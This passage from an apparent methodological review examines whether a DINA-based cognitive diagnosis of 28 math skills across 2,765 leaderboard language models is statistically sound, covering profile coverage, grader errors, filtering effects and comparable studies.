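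Even with every profile present, the theorem would be of little use for a benchmark of this size. With 903 items, an average pass rate of 0.26 and 28 attributes, $\gamma$ is about 0.51. If every item had the average gap of 0.38 and the attributes shared the items equally, the second expression would be about 100. The share of wrong profiles can't exceed 1, so this value guarantees nothing. With everything else unchanged, the expression would fall below 1 only at about 60 million items.

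Liu and colleagues could reply that the requirement is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and Gu and Xu's original simulations support that reply. One setting had 15 attributes, which allow 32,768 profiles, and 2,000 respondents, who could cover at most 6% of them. With 2,000 items, the algorithm recovered every tag and every profile in all 200 simulated data sets. Missing profiles therefore don't prevent good estimates when the DINA model is correct and each attribute has many items. But this evidence comes from particular simulations, whereas Liu and colleagues present the theorem as theoretical support for their method at benchmark scale.

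The original simulations also show why an analyst should run the algorithm from several starting points. With seven attributes, 1,000 items and 1,000 respondents, the algorithm recovered every profile in 188 of the 200 data sets. The average share of correct profiles was 0.940, which equals 188/200, so it must have recovered almost none in the other 12. Liu and colleagues use a similar algorithm but do not report comparing different starting points. Their informative prior may make such failures rarer.

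### More models do not improve the profiles

In their own simulations, Liu and colleagues varied the pass probabilities and the numbers of models, items and attributes. The next table shows the share of models with a completely correct profile when the prior probability of agreement was 0.9, as in the real analysis.

| Attributes | Items | Pass probability with and without the skills | 500 models | 1,500 models | 3,000 models |
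|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 58.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Doubling the number of models from 1,500 to 3,000 made no difference in any row, because a model's profile depends mostly on its own answers. Doubling the number of items raised the share from 61% to 94%.

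The first row is closest to the real data, which have 28 attributes, 903 items and an average gap of 0.38. In that row, the algorithm got 98.2% of individual skills right. With 30 skills per model, that is about one error for every two models.

The simulations recovered the tags almost perfectly once there were 1,000 models. But the simulated data followed the DINA model exactly, and the reference Q-matrix was wrong in only about 5% of its entries. Liu and colleagues do not say how they generated the simulated profiles. If the skills were independent, many simulated models would have one skill without another, whereas real models that are strong in one skill tend to be strong in others.

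### Estimating the assignment error

The fitted averages allow a rough estimate for the real data, but the estimate depends on what c means. The statistical model's equation defines c as the probability that a language model with all the required attributes passes an item. Liu and colleagues call c the "slipping" parameter when they report its average of 0.53, which would make it the probability that such a model fails. They also report a correlation of −0.88 between c and an item's average pass rate. This fits the "slipping" reading better, because slip rates should be lower on items that more models pass. The average pass rate for models with the required attributes would then be 0.47, not 0.53.

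If each of the 903 items tests only one of the 28 attributes, the average attribute has about 32 items. If every item also has the average pass probabilities, and half of the models have each attribute, the best rule credits a model with an attribute when the model passes at least 11 of the 32 items on the first reading, or at least 10 on the second.

| Meaning of 0.53 | Error for an attribute with 32 items | All 28 attributes right | Error for an attribute with 10 items |
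|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the skills | 0.8% | 80% | 9% |
| Slip rate | 2.0% | 58% | 13% |

The third column assumes that every attribute has 32 items and that errors are independent, so it is somewhat optimistic. Some attributes may have as few as ten reference items. The revised tags assign more items to each attribute, but an item that requires several skills gives weaker evidence about each one.

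If the DINA model is right, statements about one well-tested skill are therefore much safer than statements about a whole profile. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid whole profiles and instead report probabilities of mastery, which they average over families of models. Averaging largely cancels random assignment errors, but not errors that affect a whole family in the same way.

The "guess" rate of 0.15 is a reason to doubt the DINA model. MATH problems require a written answer, and a blind guess at a competition problem would almost never be right. When models that supposedly lack a required skill solve these items, they must therefore usually be doing something other than guessing. They may have part of the skill, the solution may have been in their training data, or the item may not require the skill.

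### Mastery and accuracy

To validate their estimates, Liu and colleagues compare each model's average mastery probability over the 28 attributes with its accuracy, and find a rank correlation of 0.96. Passing more items raises a model's estimated mastery, so a high correlation is almost inevitable, although a low one would be worrying. A random division of the 903 items into 28 groups would probably produce a similar correlation. The reported correlation therefore supports the ranking of the models, which accuracy already provides, but not the separate skills.

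A more informative check would be to hide some results and compare how well the 28-skill model and a model with a single continuous ability predict them. Arda and colleagues made this kind of comparison on five benchmarks, including MATH. They measured AUC, the probability that a statistical model gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen fail. The 2PL model, which has a single ability, reached 86.2%, and their 100-skill model reached 81.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the 2PL model, because it estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination directly, while the skill model had to predict them from the item's text. Even so, the result shows that an analyst can't assume a model with many skills will predict better than one with a single ability.

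The choice of 28 attributes also needs testing, because it came from the cluster tree and the minimum cluster size, not from a comparison of how well different numbers of attributes predict the results.

The published profiles give some evidence that the models differ in more than one dimension of ability. Models in the Qwen family have mastery levels of about 0.55 to 0.75 on nearly every attribute, and most other families have levels of 0.25 to 0.45. A single general ability could explain these differences. DeepSeek models are less even, with 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations. If that difference is real, a single ability does not describe DeepSeek models well.

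Comparisons between attributes are less informative. Average mastery is 0.50 for "integer constraints" and 0.31 for "congruence and modular", and Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are weaker at the second. But if each ability is continuous, the boundary between having and lacking a skill depends on how hard the items are. Harder items raise the boundary, so fewer models appear to have the skill.

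### The filter, the grader and LLaMA-2

The strangest result is that models based on LLaMA-2 outperform those based on its successor, LLaMA-3. The LLaMA-2 models average 0.285 accuracy, compared with 0.121 for LLaMA-3, 0.157 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.119 for LLaMA-3.2. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy shows the same pattern as mastery, so the pattern must come from the data or the choice of models, not from the DINA model.

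The 5% filter could produce such a reversal. Suppose 90 of 100 LLaMA-2 models pass 2% of the items and the other ten, fine-tuned for mathematics, pass 28.5%. The average for all 100 is under 5%, but the filter removes the 90 weak models and raises the average to 28.5%. If all the LLaMA-3 models pass 14%, the filter leaves their average unchanged. Liu and colleagues do not report how many models the filter removed from each family, so readers can't tell how large this effect was.

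The leaderboard's grader may also have contributed. In July 2024, a user reported that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72 on these items (invalid-access (2024), in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*). The leaderboard's staff later found an error in how the grader extracted answers and corrected the displayed scores. Another user then noticed that the model's displayed score was 0.31, or 31%, while its item-by-item results were still much lower (discussion started by MaziyarPanahi, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*). The staff confirmed in that discussion that they had not updated the item-level files.

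If Liu and colleagues used the uncorrected files, the filter would have removed this strong model for scoring below 5%. It could have removed other strong LLaMA-3 models too, leaving a weaker group. The paper does not state which version they used, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

A larger correction followed in February 2025, when Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, re-scored all 3,751 models submitted up to then. The old grader had marked many correct answers wrong because they weren't introduced with the required closing sentence. It also mishandled intervals, matrices and percentages. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the new grader gave models credit for 61 more items on average, or 4.66 percentage points, which is almost as large as the filter's cutoff. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for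 DeepSeek models.

Such errors can create false differences in skill because they depend on both the model's habits and the type of answer. DeepSeek's low estimate on vector operations could partly reflect answers that the old grader could not read. This is only a possibility, because Hugging Face found the largest average gains in algebra and prealgebra. Like other grader faults, the errors also violate conditional independence.

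Anyone with the stored answers could check this by grading them again with the new software, repeating the analysis without the 5% filter, and comparing the profiles. If LLaMA-2 still came out ahead, the next thing to check would be whether the labels that assign each model to a base model contain errors.

Some of the models may also be related. If the 2,765 models came in families of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same family, the estimated share of models with a skill would be only about as precise as an estimate from 108 independent models.

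Hugging Face has also archived the leaderboard, so the profiles describe an earlier generation of open-weight models, not the leading models of late 2026.

### Two smaller studies

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated even more skills from far fewer models, measuring 35 mathematical abilities in 41 models. A language model tagged the items in three benchmarks, and experts reviewed the list of abilities and a tenth of the item tags. Because the abilities are continuous, the study does not infer classes and avoids the problem of missing profiles. It still has to estimate 1,435 ability values as well as the item parameters.

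Zhang and colleagues estimated the same abilities separately on each of the three benchmarks, a check missing from Liu and colleagues' study. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in each benchmark, and 14 of them had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.66. This is encouraging, but models that are strong overall will have high estimates for every ability on every benchmark. The correlations would support separate abilities only if algebra estimates on one benchmark predicted those on another better than they predicted geometry estimates. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items often correlated only weakly even with accuracy on those items.

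*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FinCDM, which uses even less data. Experts wrote three questions for each of 70 financial concepts, and 30 models answered each of the 210 questions ten times. Three items per concept is the minimum for the DINA model, although FinCDM uses matrix factorization instead. With slip and guess rates of 0.2, three items would misclassify a model on about one concept in ten, or seven of the 70.

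Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered if its estimated probability of mastery exceeds 0.9. By this rule, GLM4 mastered 40 concepts with an overall accuracy of 63%, while one version of Doubao mastered only 34 with an overall accuracy of 84%. Even if this version of Doubao answered every question on its 34 mastered concepts correctly, it must also have answered about 69% correctly on the other 36, so the count depends heavily on the cutoff.

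They also report that the method reproduced 94% of the results, but they had fitted it to those same results. They also confirmed that Claude 3.5 had failed all six questions on two concepts that the method marked as unmastered. Those six failures were part of the evidence for the diagnosis, so new questions on the two concepts would be a better test.

### Results of the checks

The following table applies to Liu and colleagues' analysis of MATH Level 5.

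| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Passed | There are 903 items, and 34 well-chosen ones can be enough |
| Structure of the reference Q-matrix | Passed | Every attribute has at least ten items of its own |
| Structure of the revised Q-matrix | Untested | The paper prints 45 of 903 rows, and 12 of the 28 attributes have an item of their own among them |
| Every profile present | Failed | There are 2,765 models for 268 million profiles, so the consistency theorem does not apply |
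| Recovery of tags in simulations | Passed | Recovery was almost perfect with 1,000 or more models, but only for data that follow the DINA model |
| Different starting points | Untested | The paper reports no comparison |
| Number of attributes | Untested | The paper compares no other number by its predictions |
| Comparison with continuous abilities | Untested | The correlation of 0.96 with accuracy cannot replace it |
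| Independence of items | Untested | The leaderboard's old grader is a known source of dependence |
| Independence of models | Untested | The paper makes no adjustment for related models |
| Assignment of one skill | Passed for an average attribute | The estimated error is 1% to 2% if the DINA model is right, but about 10% with only ten items |
| Assignment of a whole profile | Failed | Only about 60% to 80% of profiles would be completely right |
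| Names of the skills | Untested | Nobody has tried the names on new items, and several revised tags do not fit their items |
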